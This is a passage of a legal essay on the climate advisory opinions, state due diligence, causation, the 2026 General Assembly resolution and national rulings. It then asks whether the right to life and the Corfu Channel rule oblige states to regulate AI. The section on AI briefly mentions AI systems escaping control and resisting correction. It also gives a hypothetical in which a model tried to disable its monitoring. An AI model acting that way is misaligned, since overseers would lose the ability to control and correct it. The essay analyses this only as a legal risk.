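A state has a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system, whichever treaties it has joined, and the standard of care is stringent. If it is a party to the Paris Agreement, it must also take domestic measures to meet its national target.

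The licence and the tax exemption are the state's own acts, so in this respect the case against the government is simpler than one based only on a failure to regulate. The ICJ said in paragraph 427 that a state's failure to take appropriate action, including through fossil fuel production, exploration licences and subsidies, "may constitute an internationally wrongful act". The Court did not declare every new licence unlawful, and it emphasised that the wrongful act is the breach of a duty, not the emission of gases.

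A claimant would have at least three complaints: the missing assessment, the subsidy and the absence of limits on the producer. The government would probably answer that its national emissions are falling as planned and that the importing countries are responsible for the oil they burn. *Supplement on the Climate Change Advisory Opinions* (Hunter, Salzman and Zaelke, 2025) contains a similar problem for law students, in which a state meets its target through carbon capture and foreign offsets while its own oil company expands production for export.

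The government's answer has some support in the opinion, because the ICJ considered that compliance with the climate treaties suggests substantial compliance with custom. But the Court also expressly mentioned production and licensing, which would make little sense if only domestic emissions mattered. The complaint about the assessment is probably the most promising, because the Court listed failure to conduct an environmental impact assessment as a possible wrongful act in itself (444). A judge could find that breach without deciding how much oil the state may let the company produce.

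Any state could bring the complaint. The ICJ held that the duty to protect the climate system from emissions is an obligation *erga omnes*, owed to the international community as a whole (440). Both a low-lying island that is losing its coast and a landlocked country that has suffered no identifiable damage from the oil field may therefore invoke the breach. Every party to the Paris Agreement has the same right under that treaty (441 and 442). An uninjured state may demand that the breach stop and that the responsible state compensate the victims, but it may not claim reparation for itself (443).

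A right to complain is of limited use if no court can hear the complaint. The ICJ can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and the Paris Agreement's compliance committee cannot settle disputes or determine responsibility (416). If the oil-producing state has not accepted any international court's jurisdiction, the island may be left with only diplomatic protest.

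If a court found a breach, the state would have to end it. This may require revoking the administrative or legislative measures that constitute the wrongful act (447), which here could mean the licence or the tax exemption. The state may also have to use all means at its disposal to reduce its emissions as far as its obligations require (448). If the only breach was the missing assessment, a court might order a proper assessment and a new decision, and the ministry could then approve the field again. In appropriate circumstances, the state must also promise not to repeat the breach. None of these consequences depends on proof of damage (445).

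### Causation and reparation

The ICJ held that a finding of responsibility does not require causation, but that a state seeking reparation must connect its damage to the wrongful act (433). ITLOS had similarly noted that the duty applies even when damage is difficult to trace to one state's emissions (252 of its opinion).

The ICJ kept its ordinary test for causation, "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, and considered it flexible enough for climate cases (436). It rejected some participants' argument that causation is impossible to establish for climate change, and others' argument that courts should presume it (434 and 435). The claimant must show that climate change caused a particular event or trend, and then how far the resulting damage is due to a particular state (437). Science can often establish the first link. The second depends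 on the facts of each case and is, as the Court admitted, "more tenuous" than for local pollution (438).

The island in the example would find this second connection very hard to prove. If the field causes 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, and a diligent government would have held it to 30 million, only the extra 20 million tonnes result from the breach. That is about 0.05% of the roughly 40 billion tonnes people emit worldwide each year, and the island would have to connect this fraction to the loss of its coast.

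The Court made it somewhat easier to claim reparation. A state cannot escape reparation merely because its breach was one of several causes (435). The rules on responsibility allow damage to be divided among those who caused it (430), and an injured state may sue one wrongdoer without suing the rest (431). Reparation might mean rebuilding infrastructure, restoring ecosystems or, if restoration is impossible, paying compensation (451 and 452).

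In paragraph 429, the Court also observed that science can determine each state's total contribution to global emissions, past and present. Judge Nolte rightly warned in his declaration that science cannot settle whether conduct was wrongful. Two countries may have emitted the same amount, one despite strict regulation and the other because it had none, and a court could not tell from their emissions alone which had breached its duty. The majority partly acknowledged this when it repeated that emissions in themselves are not the wrongful act. A calculation of historical emissions is therefore evidence about causation, but a court must still decide what diligence required and when.

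The Court also considered an argument that the climate treaties have replaced the general rules on responsibility. When states adopted the Paris Agreement, they recorded that its article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. The Court concluded that the article does not deal with liability, so the general rules still apply (414 to 420). This is a fair reading of the text, though it will disappoint governments that believed they had settled the matter in 2015.

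### The complaint that the Court said little about companies

Van Asselt finds the ICJ opinion potentially "underwhelming" compared with the Inter-American Court's detailed demands on corporate disclosure and supply chains. The ICJ did not suggest that companies have climate obligations of their own. It did not mention the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard from 2011, or discuss investment treaties, which companies can use to challenge new climate regulation. It also did not explain, as Colombia and Vanuatu had wanted, the legal consequences when a state fails to control private emitters, such as a duty to adopt specific legislation.

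Two judges also wanted a more concrete opinion, according to Hunter and colleagues. Judge Yusuf criticised an "excessively formalistic approach" that applied one abstract framework to all states, whatever their past emissions. Judge Bhandari thought the Court should have named specific forms of cessation, such as ending fossil fuel extraction, and given more weight to the principle that polluters should pay.

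One reply is that the General Assembly asked only about states, and that the Court's approach keeps the duty on them. A government that licenses a polluter cannot defend itself by blaming the company, because its own failure to regulate is the breach. Duties for companies would also have achieved little by themselves, since the Court has no jurisdiction over companies. Van Asselt adds that the opinion still affects businesses indirectly. Private companies are the main beneficiaries of the licences and subsidies in paragraph 427, so they stand to lose if a state has to withdraw that support.

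This reply is persuasive about who should bear the duty, but it does not answer the complaint about its content. Paragraph 282 requires rules, monitoring and enforcement without specifying whether a company must publish its emissions, submit to an independent audit or answer for its foreign subsidiaries. The Paris temperature goal partly fills that gap, but only for the climate.

### The General Assembly's vote in May 2026

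The General Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution to the opinion on 20 May 2026. The United Nations voting record shows 141 votes in favour, 8 against and 28 abstentions, with 16 members not voting. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against. China, Japan, the United Kingdom and every member of the European Union except Czechia voted in favour. Czechia, India, South Africa and Türkiye were among those that abstained.

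According to the draft the United Nations published a week earlier, the resolution welcomes the opinion as an "authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law". It calls on all states to comply with the obligations the Court identified, including by using all means at their disposal to prevent activities within their jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm. That wording covers private activities, but the resolution does not mention companies or the reasoning in paragraph 428. Precaution appears only in the preamble, in a list of the guiding principles the Court had recognised.

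Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) describes the resolution as not legally binding but notable as an affirmation of what states believe the law requires, and customary law depends partly on such beliefs. Japan and Australia had argued before the ICJ that only the climate treaties applied, and Hunter and colleagues attribute the same position to the United States, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. In 2026 Japan and Australia voted for the resolution, which acknowledges the Court's finding to the contrary. Their votes do not prove that they agree with every sentence of a long compromise text, but they make it harder for either government to return to its old argument.

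ICLRC's *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 80/263*, an analysis from a Russian research centre, reports that some of the opponents still maintained that states' climate obligations come only from the three climate treaties. This objection challenges the basis of the duty to regulate companies, at least for states outside those treaties. The United States will soon be such a state, since it gave notice in February 2026 that it would leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, with effect a year later.

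Saudi Arabia's delegate objected that advisory opinions are not binding and do not entail any institutional oversight, according to the automatic transcript published as UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026). That is true, but the customary duty binds states regardless. Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026), a report in an Italian weekly, describes a US campaign before the vote to pressure Vanuatu into withdrawing the resolution.

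Many supporters of the resolution accepted the law more readily than mechanisms to enforce it. Earlier drafts had proposed an international register of climate damage and a possible mechanism for reparation claims. ICLRC thinks the sponsors dropped these mainly to win European votes. The remaining follow-up consists of a report from the Secretary-General on ways to advance compliance, due in the session that opens in September 2027, and a debate the following year. The report must not imply that any state is responsible for a breach. The European Union insisted in *EU Statement -- UN General Assembly* (2026) that the report should not seek to establish new mechanisms either. Climate Rights International, in *UN* (2026), called the resolution flawed because the follow-up excludes any assessment of compliance.

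Vanuatu has continued to raise the ICJ opinion in the climate negotiations, and in November 2026 it argued that the opinion must guide COP31, that year's UN climate conference (PINA, *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31*, 2026).

### National courts

National judges have had more opportunities than diplomats to apply the opinions. In an August 2026 update, Hunter and colleagues describe rulings from five countries that refer to the ICJ opinion.

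Two of them concern the state's own climate policy. In September 2025 the Federal Court of Canada accepted that the opinion, though not binding, can significantly influence how judges interpret domestic law and constitutional rights. It still struck out the claim because it was poorly drafted, but allowed the claimants to amend it. In January 2026 the District Court of The Hague ruled on the Netherlands' duty to protect the residents of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. It relied on the opinion to hold that a state obliged to achieve a climate goal must do more than formally adopt a policy. Internazionale reports that the court found the government was doing too little to protect the islanders. An appeal is pending.

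In February 2026, Mexico's Supreme Court went further on precaution in a case about a neglected national park. It cited the ICJ on the link between a healthy environment and human rights, then recognised the precautionary principle and a flexible burden of proof in environmental rights cases. The residents could sue without proving that they had personally suffered harm.

The South African case is closer to the oil producer example. On 14 August 2026 the Constitutional Court reinstated an order invalidating a right to explore for oil and gas off the Wild Coast. Officials had granted the right in 2014 without considering climate change or the precautionary principle, and the majority held that consulting the public when the right came up for renewal could not fix those defects. The judges cited all three climate opinions, but used them to interpret South African environmental rights. The case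 shows that a court can cancel a permission because of how the government granted it, without setting a national limit on emissions.

In France, four campaign groups sued TotalEnergies itself, with the City of Paris intervening. They argued that the risk plan a 2017 French law requires of large companies should have included emissions from burning the company's products. On 25 June 2026 the Paris Judicial Court agreed that the law covers climate change, mainly on other grounds but citing the ICJ opinion as additional support. It ordered the company to add those emissions, and measures to address them, to its plan by 25 December 2026. It refused to set reduction targets because the legislature had left the choice of reasonable measures to companies. TotalEnergies has appealed but must still file the revised plan by the deadline.

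As Hunter and colleagues summarise them, none of the five rulings rests on paragraph 428 or holds a state internationally responsible for failing to regulate a private emitter. Each court started from a domestic statute, a constitutional right or an existing national commitment. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and Jorge Viñuales, two international lawyers quoted in the supplement, expected this kind of gradual influence through permits, impact assessments and ordinary lawsuits. Wewerinke-Singh was Vanuatu's lead counsel before the ICJ, so she had an interest in presenting the opinion as effective, but the first year of cases broadly fits the prediction.

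The opinions may be less useful to claimants in American courts than elsewhere. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that an ICJ judgment obliged the United States under international law to review the convictions of Mexican nationals, but held that the judgment was not by itself binding federal law that could override Texas's procedural rules. An advisory opinion has even less formal force, so a claimant would need a basis in domestic law for requiring the government to regulate a company.

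## The 2025 argument that states are already obliged to regulate AI

The climate opinions make a state answerable for failing to regulate a private company only if an existing duty covers the harm. Druzin and colleagues argue that, for AI, the right to life supplies such a duty. Their article appeared in March 2025, ten months after the ITLOS opinion and four months before the ICJ's, so they could draw only on the first. None of the regulation they examined dealt directly with human extinction, including the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. They therefore looked to general international law. Their argument runs as follows:

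1. AI might cause human extinction. Nobody knows the probability, but it is not zero.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so uncertainty does not excuse inaction, even outside environmental law.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies.
4. States must therefore regulate the development of AI.

The paper does not specify what form the regulation should take. Its third premise is the strongest, and its argument depends on the second much less than the paper suggests.

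### A risk that is not zero

Druzin and colleagues warn that people might lose control of AI systems more intelligent than themselves, and that such systems might pursue their goals in harmful ways that nobody intended. They accept that most experts who give these warnings do not consider extinction likely. They also place AI in the most difficult category for the law, activities where scientists disagree about whether there is a threat at all.

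A probability above zero is not enough to support a legal duty. Almost any new technology carries some remote chance of disaster, and none of the three courts held that such a chance is sufficient. The authors partly answer this by pointing to how many leading specialists are worried, which they think satisfies the Rio Declaration's condition of a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Everyone agrees that extinction would be irreversible. The dispute is about whether the threat is real, and the specialists' alarm is only indirect evidence of that.

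The article compares AI with climate change in the early 1990s. In 1991 Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, told climate negotiators that small islands could not wait for conclusive proof, because "the proof, we fear, will kill us". The comparison fits the danger of waiting, since the authors fear that people may get only one chance to keep control of an advanced system. It fits the evidence less well, because the IPCC had already published its first assessment by 1991, and AI had no equivalent body whose findings governments had approved.

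### Precaution as a general principle

For the second premise, Druzin and colleagues cite treaties on the ozone layer, the climate, the sea and biodiversity, as well as agreements that also protect human health, such as those on persistent chemicals, genetically modified organisms and food safety. They add that environmental law was concerned with people from the start. The 1972 Stockholm Declaration, for example, connects the human environment with the right to life.

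This evidence shows that precaution has spread beyond nature conservation, but not that it applies to every danger. The health treaties deal with substances and organisms that people eat, breathe or release. Under the food safety agreement, a state "may" adopt provisional measures when the science is insufficient, but it is not required to. EU courts have gone further and treated precaution as a general principle that covers public health and consumer safety, but they were interpreting EU law.

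The article's footnotes cite authorities that contradict its argument. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary international law. The organisation's Appellate Body had said in 1998 that, at least outside environmental law, the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation". Arie Trouwborst, a specialist on precaution, wrote in 2007 that in general international law the principle applied only to the environment. The article does not rebut these views.

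They also ask whether precaution obliges states to act or only justifies action. To support an obligation, they rely on the Seabed Disputes Chamber's 2011 opinion and on *Tătar v. Romania* (2009). In that case, the European Court of Human Rights referred to precaution when it found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to seriously assess certain industrial risks and inform the public. An EU judgment on electronic cigarettes required the legislature to act once it became aware of serious scientific information about possible health risks.

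The weaker reading, that states may restrict AI as a precaution, is better supported. In trade disputes over asbestos and hormone-treated beef, the WTO Appellate Body accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. A state that restricted AI because of such an opinion could cite these decisions to defend itself against a trade complaint. They do not help a claimant force a reluctant state to act, because they leave governments free to follow the majority opinion instead.

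The article goes furthest on the burden of proof. It accepts that reversing the burden lacks sufficient international support, and cites the ICJ's refusal to infer a reversal in Pulp Mills. But it still considers it logical to place the burden on AI developers, and argues that states should not authorise AI products until their potential adverse effects "are fully understood". Elsewhere it quotes an open letter's claim that not even the creators of these systems can understand them. If that is true, the proposal amounts to a ban, which is much more than any of the climate opinions requires for an uncertain risk.

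### How the article uses the ITLOS opinion

Druzin and colleagues quote paragraph 213 of the 2024 opinion in their main text, including the statement that the prospect of serious and irreversible damage makes precaution "all the more necessary". Their quotation stops before the Tribunal's reference to the best available science, which had established that danger for greenhouse gases. Without it, the passage appears to support strict precaution wherever the possible damage is grave.

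Paragraph 242 would have supported the authors' argument better. Under it, a state must adequately account for a risk even if the evidence is insufficient. The authors cite it only in a footnote, to confirm that precaution and due diligence are closely linked, and do not use its point about insufficient evidence. They may have been cautious because the sentence they quote from it concerns marine pollution from greenhouse gases. But paragraph 213 has the same limit, so they needed another source for a duty that covers AI.

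### Private companies and the right to life

Druzin and colleagues rely on a state's positive duty to protect life, which applies whoever creates the danger. They accept that human rights treaties bind states and place no direct obligations on AI companies. The UN's guiding principles on business are not binding, and a state's duty not to kill people arbitrarily covers only its own agents. To show that the duty to protect life applies even when no human being is behind the threat, they cite *Budayeva v. Russia*, where the European Court of Human Rights applied it to a natural disaster. A system that had escaped its developer's control could therefore trigger the duty too.

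The main text on this duty is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2018). The Committee consists of independent experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its general comments do not bind states, but they are the most authoritative guide to the Covenant. The Committee reads Article 6, which protects the right to life, as requiring states to exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" from private persons and entities (paragraphs 7, 18 and 21). States must have a legal framework that protects life and must supervise private bodies whose activities can kill. The Committee's examples are transport companies, hospitals and security firms.

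This wording does not exclude AI companies. The Committee also expects states to prepare, where necessary, for disasters such as radioactive accidents and massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services (26), so the duty extends beyond the environment. The third premise is sound on this point, but it is harder to determine what makes a threat foreseeable.

### How specific or imminent a threat must be

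In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights applied the "real and immediate" risk test to a threat against an identified person. The Inter-American Court also uses this test, and disputed warnings about future AI systems would probably fail it. Druzin and colleagues argue that *Osman* deals with police protection for particular individuals, and that a broader test applies to dangers facing society as a whole.

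The text of the general comment partly supports this argument. The UN Human Rights Committee requires a risk to be "personal in nature" in deportation cases (30), but not for the general duty to protect life. The dangers it says states should address include widespread ones such as disease, pollution and industrial accidents (26). A threat to everyone therefore counts as much as a threat to one person. A state may also violate Article 6 even if nobody dies (7).

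The Committee's footnotes suggest a narrower reading. It cites *Osman* for the duty of due diligence over private persons. It supports the rule that a violation does not require a death with cases about people who survived actual violence, rather than people facing a danger that has never appeared. The European judgments on dangerous activities that the article cites are similarly limited. They concerned a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes, and engineers understand the dangers of methane explosions and floods.

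The article's argument about timing relies on *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Committee considered threats to life that rising seas might create for Torres Strait islanders 10 to 15 years later. The article omits the outcome. The Committee found violations of the islanders' rights to private and family life and to their culture, but not of their right to life. It reasoned that 10 to 15 years left Australia time to protect them or, if necessary, relocate them.

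That reasoning could help either side in a case about AI. A government could argue that the danger is years away, so there is still time to act. A claimant could answer that the time matters only if the state can use it. If a system might improve itself within months and then resist correction, as the authors fear, measures taken after the first clear sign of danger might come too late. This is their best argument against requiring imminence. Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, made a similar point about the right to life in general when he compared last-minute intervention to "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted". But the argument establishes only that a threat can count before it is imminent, so a claimant would still have to show that it is foreseeable.

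Governments can hardly claim to be unaware of the threat. In September 2023 the UK's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A US government research plan from the same year listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence among long-term risks. Such statements show that governments knew of the warning, although they could still argue that it is mistaken.

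The UN Human Rights Committee mentions precaution against uncertain risks only once in its general comment, in paragraph 62, where it tells states to "pay due regard to the precautionary approach" as part of their environmental duties. Druzin and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant statement in the comment, but note that it concerns the environment. "Due regard" is also a modest requirement, since a state can consider precaution and still decide that other interests matter more.

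The Committee was much stricter about autonomous weapons, in a passage the article does not discuss. Under paragraph 65, autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgment should not be developed and put into operation unless it has been established that their use conforms with Article 6. In effect, this places the burden of proof on whoever wants the weapon. It is the closest the comment comes to the article's proposal for developers, but it applies only to weapons, which are designed to kill.

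### Duties to people abroad

Most states do not host a frontier AI developer, so their residents depend on other states to regulate. Druzin and colleagues argue that a state must address threats to life that arise in its territory, even if the victims live in another country. They rely on the general comment and on the Inter-American Court's 2017 opinion, which held states responsible for significant damage that activities under their control cause to people abroad.

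The UN Human Rights Committee requires states to regulate activities in their territory, including those of companies based there, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the right to life of people abroad (22). In an interview with Just Security, Shany and another Committee member, Christof Heyns, explained that this goes beyond the European Court's approach, which generally requires control over a place or a person. A summary record from the drafting shows "direct" in square brackets, beside "significant and foreseeable", in the related paragraph on jurisdiction. The final text keeps "direct", which a government could use in its defence. For instance, if a foreign criminal used an American model to design a weapon, the United States could argue that the criminal's decision made the model's effect indirect.

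Whether a state owes a duty to people abroad matters less for extinction than the article implies, because a system capable of killing everyone would also kill the people of the country that built it, and that country undoubtedly owes them protection. The duty to people abroad matters more for smaller disasters and for deciding who may bring a complaint.

The argument relies on human rights law partly because courts and monitoring bodies can hear cases under it. In practice, though, individuals cannot complain to the Committee about the United States, which hosts many of the leading developers, because it has not ratified the protocol that allows such complaints. Another state could bring a complaint, but the Committee could only make recommendations. The United States also disputed the Committee's views on people abroad and on private actors while the comment was still a draft. China has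 signed the Covenant but not ratified it. One possible reply is that the right to life is also customary law and so binds every state. This is widely accepted for the ban on arbitrary killing, but much less settled for a detailed duty to guard against uncertain threats by supervising companies.

### Costs and benefits

Critics of regulation, such as the law professor John McGinnis, argue that AI's benefits are substantial and certain, while experts disagree about whether it poses an existential risk. They conclude that regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration asks for cost-effective measures, not a full comparison of costs and benefits. On their reading, a government must choose the cheapest way to reach its goal but need not prove that the goal is worth the money. They also cite Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of strong precaution,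 who accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

This is a good answer to the advice to wait, because more knowledge is of little use if it arrives with the disaster. But it leaves open how much safety a government should aim for, and a government cannot identify the cheapest measure until it has decided that. Cost also matters under the right to life itself, because paragraph 21 of the general comment requires states to take only reasonable measures that do not impose "disproportionate burdens" on them.

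Lives may be at stake on both sides as well. The paper cites a UNESCO recommendation that encourages states to use AI to protect the right to life, for instance against disease outbreaks. A rule that delayed a dangerous system might also delay a treatment, and Article 6 protects the patients who need it too. The paper is right that no medical benefit could justify extinction, but that comparison assumes the disaster happens. A regulator has to compare a likely benefit with a harm of unknown probability.

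### If precaution only shapes the right to life

The ICJ later treated precaution as a guide to applying other rules. This undermines the strong form of the second premise, because a guide cannot by itself create a duty to regulate AI. The argument can still hold if Article 6 supplies the binding duty, due diligence sets the standard of care, and precaution helps determine how much evidence makes a threat reasonably foreseeable. Druzin and colleagues come close to this version when they describe precaution as a necessary element of the state's duty to protect life from grave but uncertain threats. The Inter-American Court combined the right to life and precaution in much the same way for environmental damage.

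The revised argument no longer depends on proving that precaution is a general principle of law, but it has another gap. In paragraph 62, the UN Human Rights Committee brought precaution into Article 6 through states' obligations under environmental law, and there is no comparable body of international law on AI safety. A claimant would have to argue that due diligence includes precaution wherever lives are at risk. That inference is reasonable, because a state that ignores a credible warning is careless whatever the source of the danger, but neither the Committee nor any of the three courts has drawn it.

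The argument supports a duty to investigate and to have some effective regulation, but not a duty to eliminate the risk or to make developers prove that their systems are safe. Suppose a government's own testing institute reports that a new model tried to disable its monitoring in several trials. Ignoring the report would be hard to reconcile with due diligence. But if the government ordered further tests and made the developer correct the fault before release, it would probably have done enough, even if some experts wanted the whole project stopped. European human rights law, on which the argument also relies, requires states to regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities, but leaves them considerable freedom in how they do so.

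### Legal writing since the ICJ opinion

Legal scholars have so far written very little that applies the climate opinions to the dangers of AI. The closest discussion is the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026), in which the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen warns against extending the ICJ's reasoning and argues that due diligence differs from one field to another. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, describes a much weaker duty for cyber operations than the one in environmental law. It recognises no duty to prevent harm or even to monitor networks, makes knowledge an absolute requirement, and sets a high threshold of harm.

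Jensen expects some states and commentators to borrow the Court's language anyway. He worries that, because private companies carry out most cyber activity, a duty like the one in the climate opinion would force governments to supervise networks that many have left alone, and that this supervision could endanger human rights. He also fears that the test of "plausible indications" would restrict operations that states now regard as normal. Both concerns apply to AI, which is also mostly private and which governments use for security. He is less accurate on remedies. He suggests that states that had suffered no direct harm could claim reparations for themselves, but the ICJ ruled this out.

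His objection is strongest against extending the customary duty of prevention directly from the climate to computers. It is weaker against the human rights argument, because Article 6 applies in every field and the Committee has already mentioned cyberattacks. Still, a government would probably make a similar objection, arguing that due diligence has always demanded less for software.

Mayer finds in *The ICJ’s application of customary international law to climate change mitigation* that the duty's content remains unclear even within climate law, although the ICJ applied it to every state. A lawyer who applied the duty to AI would face the same problem.

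Other authors reach conclusions similar to the 2025 article's without using the climate opinions. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, state that international law already gives people a right to government protection from catastrophic harm by AI. They cite the general comment and *Osman*, among other authorities. They use this right to show that the law could require an off-switch even for AI systems with legal rights. They therefore assume a system dangerous enough to justify the switch, and do not examine how much evidence would oblige a state to act. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) approaches cross-border harm from AI through liability, which mainly matters once damage has occurred. Compensation would be worthless after an extinction, so this approach leaves the question of prevention open.

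The duty of prevention applies to AI companies most directly as polluters. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* examines 247 computing projects announced between 2018 and 2025. It estimates that they shift 21.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions and 1.78 billion litres of freshwater use across borders in their first year, and treats this as enough to engage the customary duty. The duty covers a data centre's emissions without any analogy, because they warm the climate like any others. But a state could meet this duty in full by requiring clean electricity, without considering what AI systems the data centres were used to train.

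## Whether the duty to prevent harm reaches beyond the environment

A data centre's emissions fall within the customary duty because they harm the environment. Most of the dangers people associate with AI are not environmental. A language model might help a criminal design a virus, an AI agent might shut down a hospital's computers in another country, or fabricated videos might provoke a riot. ITLOS wrote about harm to the marine environment, and the ICJ about harm to the climate system and other parts of the environment. The right to life, on which Druzin and colleagues rely, protects people directly, but some important states have not joined the relevant treaties. The customary duty binds every state, so it matters whether that duty covers more than the environment.

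One argument for a wider duty relies on a broad reading of "environment". In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ wrote that the environment represents the living space, quality of life and "very health" of human beings. A virus that spread between countries could count as environmental harm under that description. But if every threat to health were environmental, the word would exclude very little, and even this reading does not cover damage to a hospital's computers. A more promising argument is that the environmental duty is one application of a general rule.

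### Mines in the Corfu Channel

The general rule comes from a case about naval mines. On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through Albanian waters in the strait between Corfu and the mainland. The Royal Navy had swept the channel in 1944, checked it again early in 1945 and found it clear. Off the port of Saranda, the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the *Volage* struck another while towing her. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, the explosions killed 45 officers and sailors and wounded 42. Three weeks later the British swept the channel without Albania's consent and cut 22 moored mines.

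Nobody proved who had laid the mines. Britain alleged that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance, but the judges found the evidence too weak for such a serious charge. They still held Albania responsible for the explosions, by 11 votes to 5, because it knew about the minefield and warned no one.

In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice based the duty to warn of mines on elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to knowingly allow the use of its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". The court could not rely on a 1907 convention on mines because it applied only in wartime.

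The Corfu Channel rule is not limited to pollution. The ICJ quoted it in paragraph 272 of the climate opinion, immediately after the Trail Smelter award, when it traced the origins of the duty of prevention. If the environmental duty grew out of a broader rule, that rule should also cover other cross-border harm, such as damage from hostile software.

### What "knowingly" requires

The rule covers many kinds of harm but requires knowledge by the state. The judges refused to presume that a government knows, or ought to know, about every unlawful act on its territory, or to reverse the burden of proof because it controls that territory. But a foreign state can rarely investigate there, so the judges allowed Britain to rely on indirect evidence that left no room for reasonable doubt.

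Some of that evidence concerned Albania's behaviour. Its forces watched the strait closely and had fired towards British cruisers in May 1946. When the British discovered the minefield, Albania objected to them clearing the mines but not to the mines themselves, which would be odd if someone unknown to Albania had laid them.

The court also considered whether the coastguards could have seen the mines being laid. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. The court's experts sent a blacked-out motor vessel past a lookout point on a moonless night, and observers on shore saw and heard it. The judges concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying. Even if the mines had been laid only the night before, Albania had enough time to warn the British ships, because its lookouts reported them almost two hours before the first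 explosion.

A government that learns that a company's AI system is attacking foreign networks is in much the same position as Albania in Corfu Channel. Precaution is meant for a different situation, such as that of a government that has read conflicting papers on whether some future system could escape human control. The 1949 judgment does not mention precaution, and the ICJ later attached it specifically to the duty to prevent environmental harm (paragraph 294). A claimant who relies on Corfu Channel because the harm is not environmental therefore needs a further argument to invoke precaution.

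The judgment limits a government's ability to plead ignorance. A state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory, and up to a point it must say how it used the means it had to investigate. This duty to answer questions arises only afterwards and does not oblige a state to monitor its companies in advance.

The judges also found unanimously that Britain's sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty, although the mines had already killed people. A threatened state may not simply enter another's territory to remove a danger or collect evidence, so its safety depends largely on the host government's actions. That is a good reason to give the host government a duty to act.

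### Srebrenica and the duty to prevent genocide

The ICJ drew on a case that Bosnia and Herzegovina brought against Serbia under the Genocide Convention in 1993 for its account of due diligence. In July 1995, while the case was pending, Bosnian Serb forces killed the Muslim men of Srebrenica. The International Court of Justice (2007) held that the killers had not acted on Serbia's behalf and that Serbia was not complicit, but it still held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide.

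Belgrade had unusual influence over the killers through its political, military and financial links with them. On 14 July the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, told President Slobodan Milošević of his serious concern. Belgrade could not be certain that genocide would follow, but it could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk. The International Court of Justice noted that Serbia had not shown that it took any initiative to stop the massacres.

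This judgment requires less knowledge than Corfu Channel. The duty arises when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk (431). This threshold is higher than a "plausible indication" of a potential risk, but it does not require proof that the government knew of the risk.

In paragraph 135 of the climate opinion, the ICJ quoted the 2007 judgment's main sentence on due diligence and replaced "genocide" with "[harm]". The judges evidently thought that the same standard of care could apply to both genocide and climate harm, which is good evidence that due diligence is not peculiar to environmental law.

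However, a standard of care does not create a duty. A doctor must treat patients with reasonable care, but that rule does not determine who the doctor's patients are. Serbia's duty to prevent genocide came from Article I of the Genocide Convention. In paragraph 429, the ICJ expressly declined to decide whether states have a general duty to prevent others from violating international law, and it did not return to the question in 2025.

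Older cases follow the same pattern. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, the United States complained that Britain had allowed private shipyards to supply warships to the Confederacy. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal answered that a neutral state must also amend its laws when they are insufficient. A government today could expect a similar answer if it argued that no statute allowed it to control an AI company. But Britain's duty came from the law of neutrality, just as Iran's duty in the Tehran embassy case came from the law on diplomats. These cases show how to judge a state that already has a duty to prevent something.

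The 2007 judgment would also be an awkward model for preventing a catastrophe, because a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs (431). Under the climate opinion, a state can act wrongfully by neglecting an environmental risk, even if no harm follows. A claimant worried about human extinction would therefore need to rely on the environmental duty.

### Harm through physical consequences

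*Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is the nearest thing to a general code on dangerous activities. It requires a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant cross-border harm, or at least to minimise the risk. Article 2 defines harm as harm to "persons, property or the environment", so a factory explosion that kills people in a neighbouring country counts even if it does not damage the environment.

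Article 1 limits the articles to activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences". According to the commentary, the harm must follow from the activity's physical nature under natural laws, not from an intervening policy decision. In the commentary's example, a weapons stockpile falls within the articles because the explosives might go off by accident, not because a government might use the weapons in a war.

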